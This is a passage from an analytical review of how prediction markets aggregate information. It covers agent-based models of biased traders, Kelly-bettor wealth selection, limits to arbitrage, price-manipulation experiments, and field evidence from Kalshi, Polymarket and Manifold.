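where the gap is the distance between the price and 0.5. From 0.9, the price falls to 0.58, 0.567 and 0.558. It is 0.531 after ten periods and still 0.505 after a hundred. As the price approaches 0.5, the numbers of buyers and sellers become nearly equal, so β gets smaller and the price slows down. After many periods the gap is roughly 1/(2*t*), where *t* is the number of periods.

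If traders ignore the price but listen to everyone (α = 0, σ = 1), their forecasts converge. When everybody revises every period, the range of forecasts shrinks by a factor of about √2 each time. Trading stops once the range is narrower than twice the trading cost *c*, which takes about

−2 × (1 + log₂ *c*) periods

With a cost of 0.005, this takes 13 periods, and by then the price is within about 0.002 of the fundamental value. If only 60% of traders revise each period, it takes about 28 periods.

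Relying on past prices makes the market less efficient by the measure Aldashev and colleagues use, which is how far the price ends up from the fundamental value. In both of their calculations with α = 0, the price ends up at 0.5, and complete refusal to listen only makes it take longer to get there. These calculations therefore don't support the claim in their abstract that selective listening also makes the market less efficient on its own.

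These calculations cover only the two extremes of σ. In between, confirmatory bias might by itself cause a lasting error in the price. Suppose α is 0 and σ is 0.2, so that opinion splits into two camps near 0.25 and 0.75. If 510 of 1,000 traders end up in the lower camp by chance, sellers outnumber buyers at every price between the camps. The difference is only 2% of traders, so the price would fall slowly, but it would end up near 0.25, which is a large error for such a slight majority to produce.

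### Both habits with unlimited money

When traders have both habits, Aldashev and colleagues rely on simulations. One case is simple enough to work out from their rules, however. Suppose all traders revise every period, have unlimited money and pay no trading cost. If they never listen to one another, the price ends up too high by

α × [*x*₀ + (1 − α)*x*₁ + (1 − α)²*x*₂ + …]

The *x* terms are the successive gaps from the case with no listening and α = 0, namely 0.4, 0.08, 0.067 and so on. Each period, traders move their forecasts a fraction α of the way towards a price that is still too high. The first term matters most because the price is furthest from 0.5 at the start.

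The table compares this error with the approximate error when everyone listens to everyone.

| Weight on the last price (α) | Final error if nobody listens | Final error if everybody listens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In this case the habits do not offset each other. Putting more weight on past prices always increases the error. Listening reduces it, except at the two extremes, where it has no effect.

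Listening helps by bringing extreme forecasts towards the middle, although it leaves the average forecast unchanged. At the start, 10% of forecasts are above 0.9 if nobody listens, compared with about 2% if everybody does. With fewer buyers at 0.9, the price falls faster and has less time to pull forecasts up.

### The simulations

Traders in the simulations have limited money, and a newcomer replaces anyone who runs out. Aldashev and colleagues varied α and σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and ran the market ten times for each pair of values. They repeated this with 20%, 50% and 80% of traders revising each period.

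For some values of σ, the error fell and then rose as α increased, so a market of stubborn traders did better when they gave past prices a little weight than when they gave them none. For some values of α, the error also fell and then rose as σ increased, so moderately biased traders did better than very open ones.

Both effects occur only in part of the range. In Righi's thesis version, they appear when α is below about 0.25 and σ is below about 0.4, and elsewhere the error simply rises or falls. They also depend on how often traders revise. Righi illustrates the benefit of moderate bias with α at 0.1 when a fifth of traders revise each period, and with α at 0.01 when all of them do. The working paper used 0.25 for the case where a fifth revise, so the α at which the effect appears changed considerably between versions.

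Aldashev and colleagues attribute the first effect to bankruptcy. If α is close to 0 and traders don't listen, the pessimists keep forecasting a very low price long after the market has settled higher. According to the paper, they lose money until they have to leave. In the working paper, the newcomers who replace them have random forecasts, which are higher on average than theirs. For example, if random newcomers replaced the 100 most pessimistic of 1,000 traders, the balancing price would rise from 0.5 to about 0.545.

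A slightly higher α raises the pessimists' forecasts towards the price before their money runs out, so fewer of them leave and the price ends up closer to 0.5. If α rises further, the high starting price raises everyone's forecasts and the error grows again. Listening also protects pessimists, because they adopt part of other people's higher forecasts.

The explanation for the second effect is less convincing. Aldashev and colleagues argue that very open traders absorb too much of the early upward pull from the starting price and pass it on to one another. But conversation can't raise the average forecast, and it reduced the error when traders had unlimited money.

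Their last proposition is also confusing. They write that a higher σ reduces the error when α is high and increases it when α is low, but then explain why the opposite should happen. The claim fits the explanation only if σ measures bias rather than openness. Righi repeats the claim in the thesis, even though bias there is measured as 1 − σ.

### Taking away the bankruptcies

Righi, Carletti and Aldashev (2012) tested their result in a follow-up study, *Behavioral Biases and Informational Inefficiency in an Agent-Based Financial Market*. They changed one assumption at a time and ran each setting 100 times. They started from the version in which a newcomer takes over the original forecast of the trader she replaces.

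| Version of the model | Can the error fall and then rise as α increases? | Can it fall and then rise as σ increases? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers take over the original forecast | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomers have random forecasts | Yes, more strongly | No |
| Only traders who have just revised can trade | Yes | Yes |
| Unlimited money | No | No |

In the last row, where nobody could go bankrupt, the error rose almost steadily with α and, to a smaller extent, with confirmatory bias. This is the same pattern as in the calculation above, although only a fifth of these traders revised each period. The offsetting therefore comes from the way traders leave and enter the market, not from past prices and selective listening cancelling each other in the forecasts.

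The second row seems to conflict with the working paper, which also used random newcomers but reported that moderate bias could be better than little. The stopping rules also differed. The earlier simulations stopped once the price moved by less than 0.0001 in a period, or after 100 periods at most, while the later ones continued until it moved by less than 0.000001. At least one of the two original effects is therefore sensitive to details that have little to do with psychology.

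Both effects remained when only the revisers could trade. In this version, the error was more likely to fall and then rise with α when many traders revised each period, whereas in the original model this was more likely when few did.

### Who goes bankrupt?

The explanation requires pessimists to run out of money, but the published rules suggest that optimists would run out instead. Sellers receive the price minus the trading cost, and buyers pay the price plus that cost. Pessimists sell, so their cash grows. In the follow-up study, every trader starts with 10 units of cash, so one who buys every period at a price of 0.55 runs out after 18 purchases.

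The explanation still fails if we count profits instead of cash. The working paper also tracks each trader's wealth, which rises for a seller when the price falls. A trader who sells at 0.9 before the price drops to 0.58 gains 0.32, minus the trading cost. Once the price is steady, she loses only 0.005 per period.

The simulations may not have followed the published rules. Righi and colleagues report that, with random newcomers, traders with low forecasts were much more likely to leave, and most survivors' original forecasts had been close to the starting price. In one setting, their chart of final forecasts covers only 0.6 to 0.8, as one would expect if pessimists went bankrupt.

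Even then, the explanation fits only the version with random newcomers. If a failed pessimist's replacement starts with the same low forecast, she begins by selling, which pushes the price down, so she can't be the reason it stays too high. The simulations are good evidence that bankruptcy produces the offsetting effect, but the papers don't explain convincingly how.

### The starting price and the missing rational trader

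All the simulations that vary both habits start from a price of 0.9. The starting price affects the results under Righi and colleagues' own equations, although they write that it makes no difference as long as it isn't 0.5. When α is 1 and everybody revises, the price stays wherever it starts. When α is 0.3, nobody listens, and money is unlimited, the final error is 0.16 for a starting price of 0.9 and 0.07 for one of 0.6.

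A starting price below 0.5 would be a useful test of the offsetting effect. Optimists and pessimists would swap roles, but under the cash rule buyers would still pay and sellers would still receive cash, so the pattern of bankruptcies might not simply reverse.

Ten runs per setting is few, but random variation between runs is a smaller concern. In the later study with 100 runs, Righi and colleagues found that differences between runs were about a tenth as large as the effects they discuss.

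The model has no fully rational traders to compare the others with. Righi treats traders as fully rational when they ignore the price and listen to everyone, but a rational trader in Grossman's market learns a great deal from the price. Ignoring the price works here only because the first price contains no information. If the bankers who set it had known something about the company, traders would have been wrong to ignore it.

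Righi also concludes that irrationality, rather than incomplete information, allows prices to stay away from the fundamental value. The simulations can't support such a general claim. They don't vary how much the traders know at the start. The asset also never pays anything, so a trader who knew that the fundamental value was 0.5 couldn't profit from a price stuck at 0.6.

Aldashev and colleagues see their result as a counterpart to Gode and Sunder's finding about random traders. The comparison is too favourable to their model, because Gode and Sunder needed only a rule against trading at a loss, whereas this result needs a particular mix of stubbornness, memory and bankruptcy, and nothing in the model leads traders towards that mix.

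### Later models

Aldashev and colleagues proposed an experiment like that of Haruvy and colleagues, in which people trade and predict prices, but with participants also able to share some information. Recording both the price and each person's forecasts could show whether traders really ignore opinions far from their own. Most later work has continued to use simulations and has focused more on how prices fluctuate than on how accurate they are.

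Bowden (2015), in *A model of information flows and confirmatory bias in financial markets*, connected traders in a network and let them trade on their neighbours' views and their own assessment of future prices. Confirmatory bias made prices less volatile and extreme changes rarer, because biased traders changed their minds less and so traded less. But when traders who knew the fundamental value traded little, the bias made extreme price changes more common, apparently because the biased traders acted together more.

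The threshold rule is also only one way to describe the bias. Under that rule, two people who meet either move closer in their beliefs or keep the beliefs they had. In *A financial market model with confirmation bias* (Cafferata and Tramontana, 2019), optimists and pessimists instead tend to pay more attention to evidence that supports what they already believe. Their beliefs move further apart, so more contact with evidence can increase disagreement. An offsetting effect that depends on pessimists gradually becoming more optimistic might disappear under this assumption.

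In *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014), D'Errico, Stefani and colleagues let traders' confidence in one another change along with their opinions and the price. They also proposed estimating who listens to whom from social network data, so that σ would be measured instead of assumed.

The closest comparison with real prices comes from a prediction market. In *Opinion Dynamics Explain Price Formation in Prediction Markets*, Restocchi, McGroarty and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 traders who exchange opinions by Deffuant's rule and then bet on an event. Unlike the traders of Aldashev and colleagues, these traders trade more the further their opinion is from the price, and they don't use the price to form their opinions. The researchers compared the simulated price changes with those in 3,385 political markets on PredictIt, an American exchange, looking at how common extreme changes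 are and how long turbulent periods last.

The simulated prices most closely resembled the real ones when traders listened to anyone whose opinion was within 32 percentage points of their own and moved a tenth of the way towards that person's view. The fit was much worse with a threshold below about 26 points, where opinions split into lasting camps. Restocchi and colleagues infer that traders in such markets usually hold similar but not identical views.

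That is indirect evidence about how people listen, since the study did not observe any conversations. Every combination of settings reproduced the main features of real prices to some degree, so the choice of 32 points depends on fairly small differences in fit. And the study can't show whether listening made prices more accurate, because it assumed every simulated event had a 50% chance of happening and no news arrived while the market was open.

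## Whether wealth and arbitrage correct the price

Traders who make the mistakes described so far should lose money to traders who don't, so many economists have expected markets to limit the damage to prices on their own. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who push a price away from its proper level must on average buy high and sell low, which they can't afford to do for long.

The price comes to reflect what informed traders know, even if nobody learns anything, when three conditions hold. First, traders with mistaken beliefs must lose money on average, and better-informed traders must gain it. Second, these losses must make the mistaken traders trade less, and the gains must let the informed trade more. Third, each trader's influence on the price must be proportional to the money they bring to the market.

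Wealth takes time to change hands. Arbitrage, in the loose sense of trading to profit from a mispricing's correction, could work faster because informed traders who already have enough money can move the price as soon as they notice an error.

### Market selection

Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied the slow mechanism, which economists call market selection. In 1992 they showed that a trader with correct beliefs can still fail to survive if she bets the wrong amount. Suppose each contract in a long series costs 50 cents and pays off with a true probability of 60%. A trader who knows this and stakes her whole wealth every time, like Manski's risk-neutral traders, has a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten contracts. A trader who wrongly believes the probability is 55%, but stakes only a tenth of his wealth each time, will almost certainly grow rich in the long run.

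Blume and Easley found in 2006 that if traders are equally patient, choose how much to save, and can bet on every possible event, those whose beliefs are closest to the truth end up with all the wealth, whatever their taste for risk. If some bets are unavailable, a trader with mistaken beliefs can survive, for example because her mistake leads her to save more.

### Wealth as a record of past accuracy

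Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what selection does to a prediction market. Their traders follow the Kelly criterion, which means staking the share of wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run:

share staked on "yes" = (belief − price)/(1 − price)

A trader whose belief is below the price stakes a fraction (price − belief)/price of their wealth on "no". This stake maximizes expected logarithmic utility, so the price is again the average belief weighted by wealth. The table follows two traders through one contract priced at 60 cents.

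| | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event will happen | 80% | 40% |
| Wealth before | $50 | $50 |
| Stake | $25 on "yes" | $16.67 on "no" |
| Wealth if the event happens | $66.67 | $33.33 |
| Wealth if it doesn't | $25 | $75 |

If the same two traders then bet on another event of the same kind, the price will be 66.7 cents if the first event happened and 50 cents if it didn't. The price moves towards the belief of whoever did better, even though neither trader has changed her mind.

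In general, each trader's wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (her probability for what happened/the market's probability for it)

This is Bayes' rule with wealth in place of probability. Someone who initially thought the two traders were equally likely to be right would put the first trader's chance of being right at 66.7% after seeing the event happen. That is also her new share of the money.

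The rule limits how much less accurate the market can be than its best trader. A forecast's log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Over any series of contracts, the market's total log loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/her starting share of the wealth). If she starts with 1%, the limit is 4.6 in total, or less than 0.005 per contract over 1,000 contracts, which is small compared with the 0.69 loss of a 50% forecast.

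Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 Kelly bettors who bet on the same kind of event 150 times, with fixed beliefs about its probability scattered between 0 and 100%. The price stayed very close to the frequency with which the event had happened so far, even though no bettor learned from the outcomes.

Selection takes longer when the losing traders' beliefs are closer to the truth. If the true probability is 80% in the example above, the first trader will typically hold 90% of the wealth after about seven contracts. If the true probability is 60% and the two traders believe 60% and 55%, she will need about 430 contracts to reach the same share. Traders could complete that many sports contracts in a season, but 430 presidential elections would take more than 1,700 years.

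Caution slows the process further. Many bettors stake only a fraction of what the Kelly criterion recommends, which has the same effect as moving their beliefs part of the way towards the price. When all 100 simulated bettors staked a fifth of the recommended amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread and the price never settled. The price followed recent results roughly as an adaptive forecast with *w* = 0.04 would. For an event with a true probability of 50%, such a forecast is typically off by about seven percentage points, however long the market runs.

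The guarantee has a more basic limit for aggregating private signals, because it is relative to the best single trader, while the fundamental value depends on all traders' information combined. In the earlier example of ten traders with equally reliable signals, the average belief was 54% and the pooled probability was 83.5%. If these traders bet on a long series of events, wealth doesn't move systematically towards any of them, because they are all equally good. Luck still makes some of them richer, and the price then depends on fewer people's signals. Selection can close the gap only if some trader already infers more from the price than the rest, for instance by noticing that events priced at 54 cents happen much more than 54% of the time.

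### Limits to arbitrage

A trader who spots a mispricing may still be unwilling to bet much on its correction. In 1990, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann gave one reason, which they called noise-trader risk. In their model, two assets pay the same fixed dividend, but noise traders' opinion of one of them varies unpredictably. Rational traders have short horizons and must sell to the next generation at whatever the price is then. They therefore treat the asset as risky although its dividends are certain, and its price can stay far from its value.

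Suppose an asset costs 60 now and will certainly pay 70 later. A trader who can wait for the payment will buy as much as she can, but one who must sell next month cares only about next month's price. If she expects that price to average 62 with a standard deviation of 12, then under the usual demand formula she buys a thirty-sixth of what she would buy if the standard deviation were 2.

The model also undermines the premise that mistaken traders lose money. Noise traders who are moderately optimistic on average hold more of the risky asset than rational traders do. Their unpredictability keeps the asset's price low and its return high, so they can earn more than the rational traders. They also take more risk, so a higher average return doesn't guarantee that they survive.

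Prediction markets suffer less from this problem, because a contract pays out on a known event and anyone who can hold it until then can ignore what noise traders think. But holding the contract ties up money. If a contract worth 97 cents costs 94 and pays out in a year, the expected return is 3.2%, and a trader who can earn 5% safely won't buy it to correct the mispricing.

During the 2024 American presidential election, arbitrage did not close a price gap between two prediction markets. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, report that over the last month of the campaign, Donald Trump's price averaged 59.5 cents on Polymarket, an offshore exchange that uses cryptocurrency, and 2.4 cents less on Kalshi. Before fees, someone who bought Trump on Kalshi and his opponent, Kamala Harris, on Polymarket would have paid about 97.6 cents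 for a pair of contracts that was nearly certain to pay a dollar. But Polymarket was officially closed to American customers, which kept many Kalshi users from making this trade. A single trader had also built a position of more than $30 million on Trump on Polymarket. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of the gap came from that position.

Prices are also corrected only if someone thinks the market is worth the effort. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 races for the House of Representatives six days before the election, and they attracted only $236,000 in total. A trader who bet against Kalshi's prices using forecasts from FiveThirtyEight, a website with a statistical model based on polls, would have earned 58 cents for every dollar staked. The same strategy lost money in the presidential contracts. Six days of one election are a small sample, but this is the pattern to expect if informed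 traders go where they can bet large sums.

### When information costs more than it earns

Informed traders must also profit after paying for their information. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (Pastushkov, 2024) simulates 100 traders who learn by trial and error whether to buy information. In each period, roughly a trading day, a trader can either buy a signal that reveals the asset's next payoff exactly or estimate the payoff from average past growth. Traders favour the choice that has earned them the highest average return, with a bonus added for choices they have rarely tried.

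In one version, where traders invest all their money whenever they think the asset is cheap, prices became less accurate as the signal became more expensive, and informed trading almost disappeared at high costs. A rough calculation explains this result. The payoff changes by about 1% a day, and a trader who knew the change in advance and bought only before rises not yet reflected in the price would gain about 0.4% a day on average. Traders start with an average of 500 units of money, so the information is worth about 2 units a day. If it costs 4, selection works against the better-informed traders because they become poorer.

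In the other version, traders also learn what share of their wealth to invest, from 1% to 100%. When signals were cheap, this made prices less accurate, because some traders invested less to keep the price low. When signals were expensive, it made prices more accurate, and informed traders kept a sizeable share of the wealth. Pastushkov attributes their survival to having learned to invest little while trying out the uninformed strategy, which protected the money they later used when they were informed.

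### The marginal trader

Robert Forsythe and colleagues proposed in 1992 that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price, even if the average participant is biased. They were trying to explain the success of the Iowa Electronic Markets, where a narrow group of traders had forecast elections well despite familiar biases. Under this marginal-trader hypothesis, accurate prices don't require a long process of selection. The evidence came from a 1988 market open only to members of the University of Iowa, in which nobody could invest more than $500.

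Crane and Strumpf tested the hypothesis on a much larger market, using anonymised records of Kalshi's 2024 election contracts. Kalshi supplied the data and has an interest in the answer. Purchases came to $338 million in about a month. The traders did not resemble the electorate, since 86% were men and just over half were under 30. Most of their money came from strongly Democratic areas, yet they bet about 60% of it on Republican candidates.

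Kalshi's records don't include how traders voted, so Crane and Strumpf used the 2024 vote in each trader's zip code. A trader from an area that voted 80% for Trump counted as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. They compared the share of money that "Republicans" and "Democrats" put on Republican candidates. If people bet on the side they prefer, the gap between the two shares should be large.

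| Trades placed | Share of traders | Share of volume | Partisan gap, in points | Return on money traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 6.8 | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 6.9 | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 4.5 | −9.5% |
| More than 100 | 5.3% | 93.3% | −0.2 | About +1% |

Traders who made more than 100 trades supplied 93% of the volume, and their positions had no detectable link with local politics. Casual traders leaned towards their area's party, but they had too little money for it to matter. The estimate for heavy traders is not very precise, and a regression that also accounts for age and sex can't rule out a link nearly half as strong as the one among people who traded once.

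The result is also weaker than it looks, because most heavy traders' money came from people who held positions on both sides of the same contract. Such a trader may be earning small margins by buying from one person and selling to another, so her position at any moment is weak evidence of her opinion. Heavy traders who bet mainly on one side did have a partisan gap of 4.8 points. Their gap was about 20 points between areas that voted more than three-quarters for one party and areas that voted as heavily for the other. So even heavy traders tended to share their neighbours' view of the election when they took one.

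Crane and Strumpf argue that the two-sided traders paid fair prices, since 50.7% of their purchases won at an average price of 51.4 cents. But someone who buys both sides will pass this test almost regardless of whether the prices are fair. A trader who buys Trump at 57 cents and Harris at 43 wins one of two bets at an average price of 50 cents, whether Trump's true chance is 40% or 80%.

One election also can't show that the price was right. In the final month, Kalshi put Trump's chance at about 57%, and the poll-based models put it at 50% or 51%. Trump won, so Kalshi had the better Brier score. The data are fairly good evidence that an unrepresentative group of traders can produce a price that doesn't follow its politics. They don't show where the information in the price came from. Kalshi's price moved closely with prices on other exchanges, so its heavy traders may partly have been copying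 those.

If rich, active traders keep political preferences from affecting the price, limiting their bets should allow those preferences to affect it. PredictIt capped each trader's stake at $850 per contract. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Democrats placed 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans placed 58%. This 22-point gap is much larger than any in the table, but it is not strictly comparable with them. PredictIt's data include each person's registered party, and only 239 of the traders were registered with one of the two main parties.

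Another way to find the traders who matter is to look for those whose orders carry information. In *Price formation in field prediction markets*, Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2024) adapted Albert Kyle's 1985 model, in which informed orders arrive mixed with random ones and the price responds to the total. They used it to identify traders whose orders moved the price and added a significant amount of information to it. In the paper's 2022 version, the combined effect of all other traders on the price was consistent with noise trading. This result fits the marginal-trader hypothesis better than the absence of a partisan gap does, because it concerns information directly.

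A 2026 analysis described by The Jerusalem Post similarly found that market makers and skilled traders were less than 3.5% of accounts but took over 30% of the profits, while 67% of accounts lost money and largely funded those gains. The informed minority's orders predicted both the next price change and the final outcome, and prices were closer to the outcome when this minority did more of the trading. So mistaken traders lose money to informed ones, as they must for the argument to hold, but steady losses also mean that traders keep making new mistakes.

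### Pushing prices at random

If informed traders correct errors, a price that someone has moved for no reason should soon return to its earlier level. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, a website where people bet with a currency that they could at the time convert into charitable donations. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bet until the price rose five points in the first group, bet until it fell five points in the second, and left the third alone.

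Their bets opened a ten-point gap between the first two groups. The gap would have closed if the market had fully corrected the prices.

| Time since the bet | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| One week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

After 60 days, more than half of the original push remained in the price. Prices corrected faster in busier markets. After one week, they had recovered by 33% in markets with an above-median number of traders and by 17% in the rest. Recovery was 47% where Metaculus, another forecasting site, had a forecast on the same question, and 23% elsewhere, though this difference could be due to chance. An outside forecast gives traders a reason to think the price is wrong.

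Rasooly and Rozzi explain the slow recovery with a simulation of traders who have fixed beliefs and limited money. They start with eleven traders and push the price from 50 to 55 cents. The traders respond by selling, but because they are risk-averse, each sells only a limited amount. Even after everyone has adjusted, the price has recovered by only about 40%. With more traders, there is more money in the market and the price recovers further. It recovers less if traders also revise their beliefs towards the price, and not at all if they trust the price completely.

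Here, learning from the price helps to preserve an error, although earlier sections treated it as the cure for cursed trading. Learning from the price isn't necessarily a mistake, because a trader who sees the price rise by five points can't tell whether the buyer knew something, and most buyers who move a price that far may well have a reason.

The markets were also very small. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market in which a five-point move would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, or $2. Under the site's pricing formula, a trader who knew the right price was 50 cents would expect to gain about ten cents by reversing a $2 push. Few people would search for errors to earn ten cents, so the experiment provides little evidence about markets where correcting a five-point error is worth thousands of dollars.

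A follow-up with 110 markets in a currency exchangeable for dollars removed part of this doubt. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again partly recovered over six days. They recovered faster than in the main experiment, but the difference was too uncertain to attribute to real money. The researchers expect a push of the same size to last longer in a very large market, because undoing it would take more capital and traders would take such an expensive bet more seriously, but nobody has tested this.

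Earlier evidence suggested that prices correct much faster. When the economist Colin Camerer placed large random bets at racetracks, their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. But Camerer cancelled his bets after about 12 minutes, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi left their money in the market.

### A large trader among followers

How far can one person with a lot of money and a wrong opinion move the price? *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* gives a simple answer for its simulated election market when the other traders are right on average and don't herd:

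price error = large trader's share of the capital × large trader's error

In Beygelzimer and colleagues' market, the price is an average of traders' valuations weighted by wealth, so a trader with 30% of the money whose valuation is 20 points too high raises the price by 6 points.

In the simulations, one large trader competed with 100 well-informed ones and needed about 40% of all the capital to cause a meaningful error. But the large trader's valuation was only 10 points too high, so even 40% of the capital would move the price by just 4 points. The formula has no threshold below which a trader's capital stops affecting the price. A trader with the same valuation and 10% of the capital would move the price by one point, which would be hard to distinguish from the simulated price's ordinary fluctuations.

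Herding makes the error larger. In this model, it means that each ordinary trader gives a weight of *h* to the current price and 1 − *h* to her own valuation. The following calculation is ours, based on the paper's equations, and assumes that ordinary traders have no stubbornness, so their own valuations follow the latest evidence. Let ρ be the large trader's share of the capital, Δ the large trader's error and δ the price error. Ordinary traders then value the contract (1 − *h*)δ below the price, and the large trader values it Δ − δ above. Orders are proportional to capital and to these differences, so buying and selling balance when

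(1 − ρ)(1 − *h*)δ = ρ(Δ − δ)

which gives

δ = ρΔ/[ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − *h*)]

The table shows the result for the trader with 30% of the capital and an error of 20 points.

| Weight on the price (*h*) | Price error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 points |
| 0.25 | 7.3 points |
| 0.5 | 9.2 points |
| 0.75 | 12.6 points |
| 0.9 | 16.2 points |
| 1 | 20.0 points |

Herding has the same effect as taking money from the ordinary traders. At *h* = 0.5 they bet half as much against any given error, like Kelly bettors who stake half the recommended amount. At *h* = 1 they never bet against the price, so the large trader alone sets it.

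The formula treats everyone's share of the capital as fixed. In the simulations, the large trader could run out of money, and the error faded. Small and moderate amounts of herding had little effect on how quickly this happened, but when ordinary traders relied entirely on the price, the price recovered more slowly and swung back and forth. Well-informed traders profited from the large trader's presence, so wealth moved toward them, as selection requires. But a contract on a single election pays out only after the result is known, when a more accurate price is no longer useful.

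## How accurately prediction markets aggregate information in practice

Researchers studying a real market cannot list everything the traders knew, so they cannot compute the fundamental value and compare the price with it. Rasooly and Rozzi partly avoided this problem by moving prices with random bets, which they knew carried no information. Most field studies instead compare ordinary prices with a rival forecast, a probability calculated from public information, or the eventual outcome.

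A price that beats every public forecast must reflect something the forecasts leave out, such as private information or a better use of public information, but it may still miss most of what the traders know. In the running example, the public forecast is the starting belief of 50, which is typically off by 10. The cursed traders' price is typically off by 5, which would look impressive in a field study, but someone who saw all 100 signals would typically be off by only 1.

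A probability calculated from public information can show whether the price responds by the right amount to public news, but not to news that only some traders have. Comparing prices with outcomes is easiest, but the results are the hardest to interpret because a market can be perfectly calibrated even if its prices contain no private information.

### Tomorrow's high temperature

Kalshi lists contracts on the next day's high temperature in several American cities. Each contract covers a narrow range, and its price gives a probability for that range. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) turns these prices into a single forecast by averaging the midpoints of the ranges, weighted by price. If 80–81°F costs 20 cents, 82–83°F costs 50 and 84–85°F costs 30, the market's forecast is 82.7°F.

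Crosier compared the market with six public forecasts on 7,590 city-days across seven cities. The best forecast was the US National Weather Service's National Blend of Models. At 11 a.m. the day before, it was typically off by 2.70°F and the market by 2.44°F. But traders can read all six forecasts, so Crosier also combined them, with weights estimated from earlier days. The table shows how much smaller the market's error was. The last column includes thinly quoted markets, which Crosier's main results leave out.

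| Time of forecast | Lead over the best forecast | Lead over the combination | Lead over the combination, all markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. the day before | 9.8% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 7 p.m. the day before | 10.0% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| About 9 a.m. on the day | 11.4% | 3.0% | 0.7% |

A good average of public forecasts would therefore have most of the market's advantage over the best forecast. Crosier cites a study of another exchange, ForecastEx, that found the same pattern.

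The remaining lead may also come from public information. One of the six forecasts, LAMP, uses live readings from weather stations and comes out every hour, but the archive Crosier used keeps only four a day. The combination therefore used a LAMP forecast that was two hours old at 11 a.m. and four hours old at 7 p.m., while traders could read the latest one. The market's lead was largest at 7 p.m., when the LAMP forecast was oldest, and smallest on the final morning, when the forecast was about 20 minutes old. Three comparisons are weak evidence, but this pattern is what we would expect if the lead came mainly from traders having fresher public data.

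When the National Blend forecast for Chicago changed, a 1°F revision was associated with a market move of only about 0.02°F around the time of publication. Crosier concludes that traders already had the information in the updates. Traders would also react weakly if they clung to earlier prices, although the market's accuracy makes this less likely. A direct test, which Crosier does not report, would check whether combining the updated forecast with the price is more accurate than using the price alone. If it is, traders did not fully use the update.

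### Live basketball games

*When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) studies how fast Kalshi prices react to public news during 1,438 professional basketball games. It estimates each team's chance of winning, minute by minute, from the pregame price, the score, the time left and similar facts. When this estimate rose by 10 percentage points within a minute, the price rose by only about 6.4 percentage points.

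When the price had risen 10 points less than the benchmark, it rose another 2 points on average over the next five minutes. Angelini and De Angelis also subtract later changes in the benchmark, which gives 4.6 points, and they treat this as stronger evidence of slow adjustment. But the difference between the two figures implies that the benchmark moved back towards the price by about 2.6 points. A correct probability would not move back predictably, so part of the original gap was probably an error in the benchmark.

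One possible cause is that the benchmark's listed inputs don't include which team has the ball. A basket usually gives the ball to the other side, so it is worth less than the change in the score suggests, and an efficient price should move less than the benchmark. If so, the figure of 6.4 exaggerates the underreaction. The further 2-point rise in the price is better evidence that some of the underreaction was real.

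Underreaction was usually smaller after eye-catching events such as three-point shots, lead changes and scoring runs. This difference shrank when trading was thin. Angelini and De Angelis estimate that it disappeared when their measure of illiquidity was almost two standard deviations above average, and that beyond that point eye-catching events made underreaction worse. The effects are small. In a typical market, an event one standard deviation more eye-catching than average reduced underreaction by about a quarter of a point.

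Cursed traders, who neglect other people's information, give public news too much weight in the price, so cursedness is not an obvious explanation for the underreaction. Traders who forecast partly from the last price would underreact to every play. Trading costs could have the same effect even if everyone were rational. Someone who traded on the gaps would have gained about 0.4 cents per contract at the midpoint between the bid and the ask, but lost 1.2 cents after paying the spread. The underreaction was much the same when Angelini and De Angelis left out old quotes, so inactive markets don't explain it. Its link with thin trading favours trading costs over reliance on the last price, but ruling out that reliance would require traders' own forecasts, which the data don't include.

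### Prices too close to 50 cents

Le measured calibration in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The table uses the slopes of the lines fitted to the Kalshi data, without the intercepts, to estimate the chance that an event priced at 70 cents would happen.

| Subject | In the last hour | Two days to a week before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 83% | 81% |
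| Sports | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Crypto | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 71% | 69% |

Political prices were too close to 50 cents at almost every horizon on both exchanges. Weather prices were too extreme in the last hours before closing. This is consistent with Crosier's result, because Crosier tested whether the market's best guess was accurate, and traders can guess well but be too sure of their guess. Crosier's comparison also ends on the morning of the day being forecast, before the hours when weather prices are probably at their worst.

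Kalshi's political prices were least well calibrated in large trades, with a calibration slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts. This is surprising because large trades carry more information in standard models. The difference was not reliable on Polymarket. Le estimates that about half of the variation in slopes across subjects, horizons and trade sizes is statistical noise. The estimates for politics may be less certain than the number of trades suggests, since a single national swing can settle many contracts at once.

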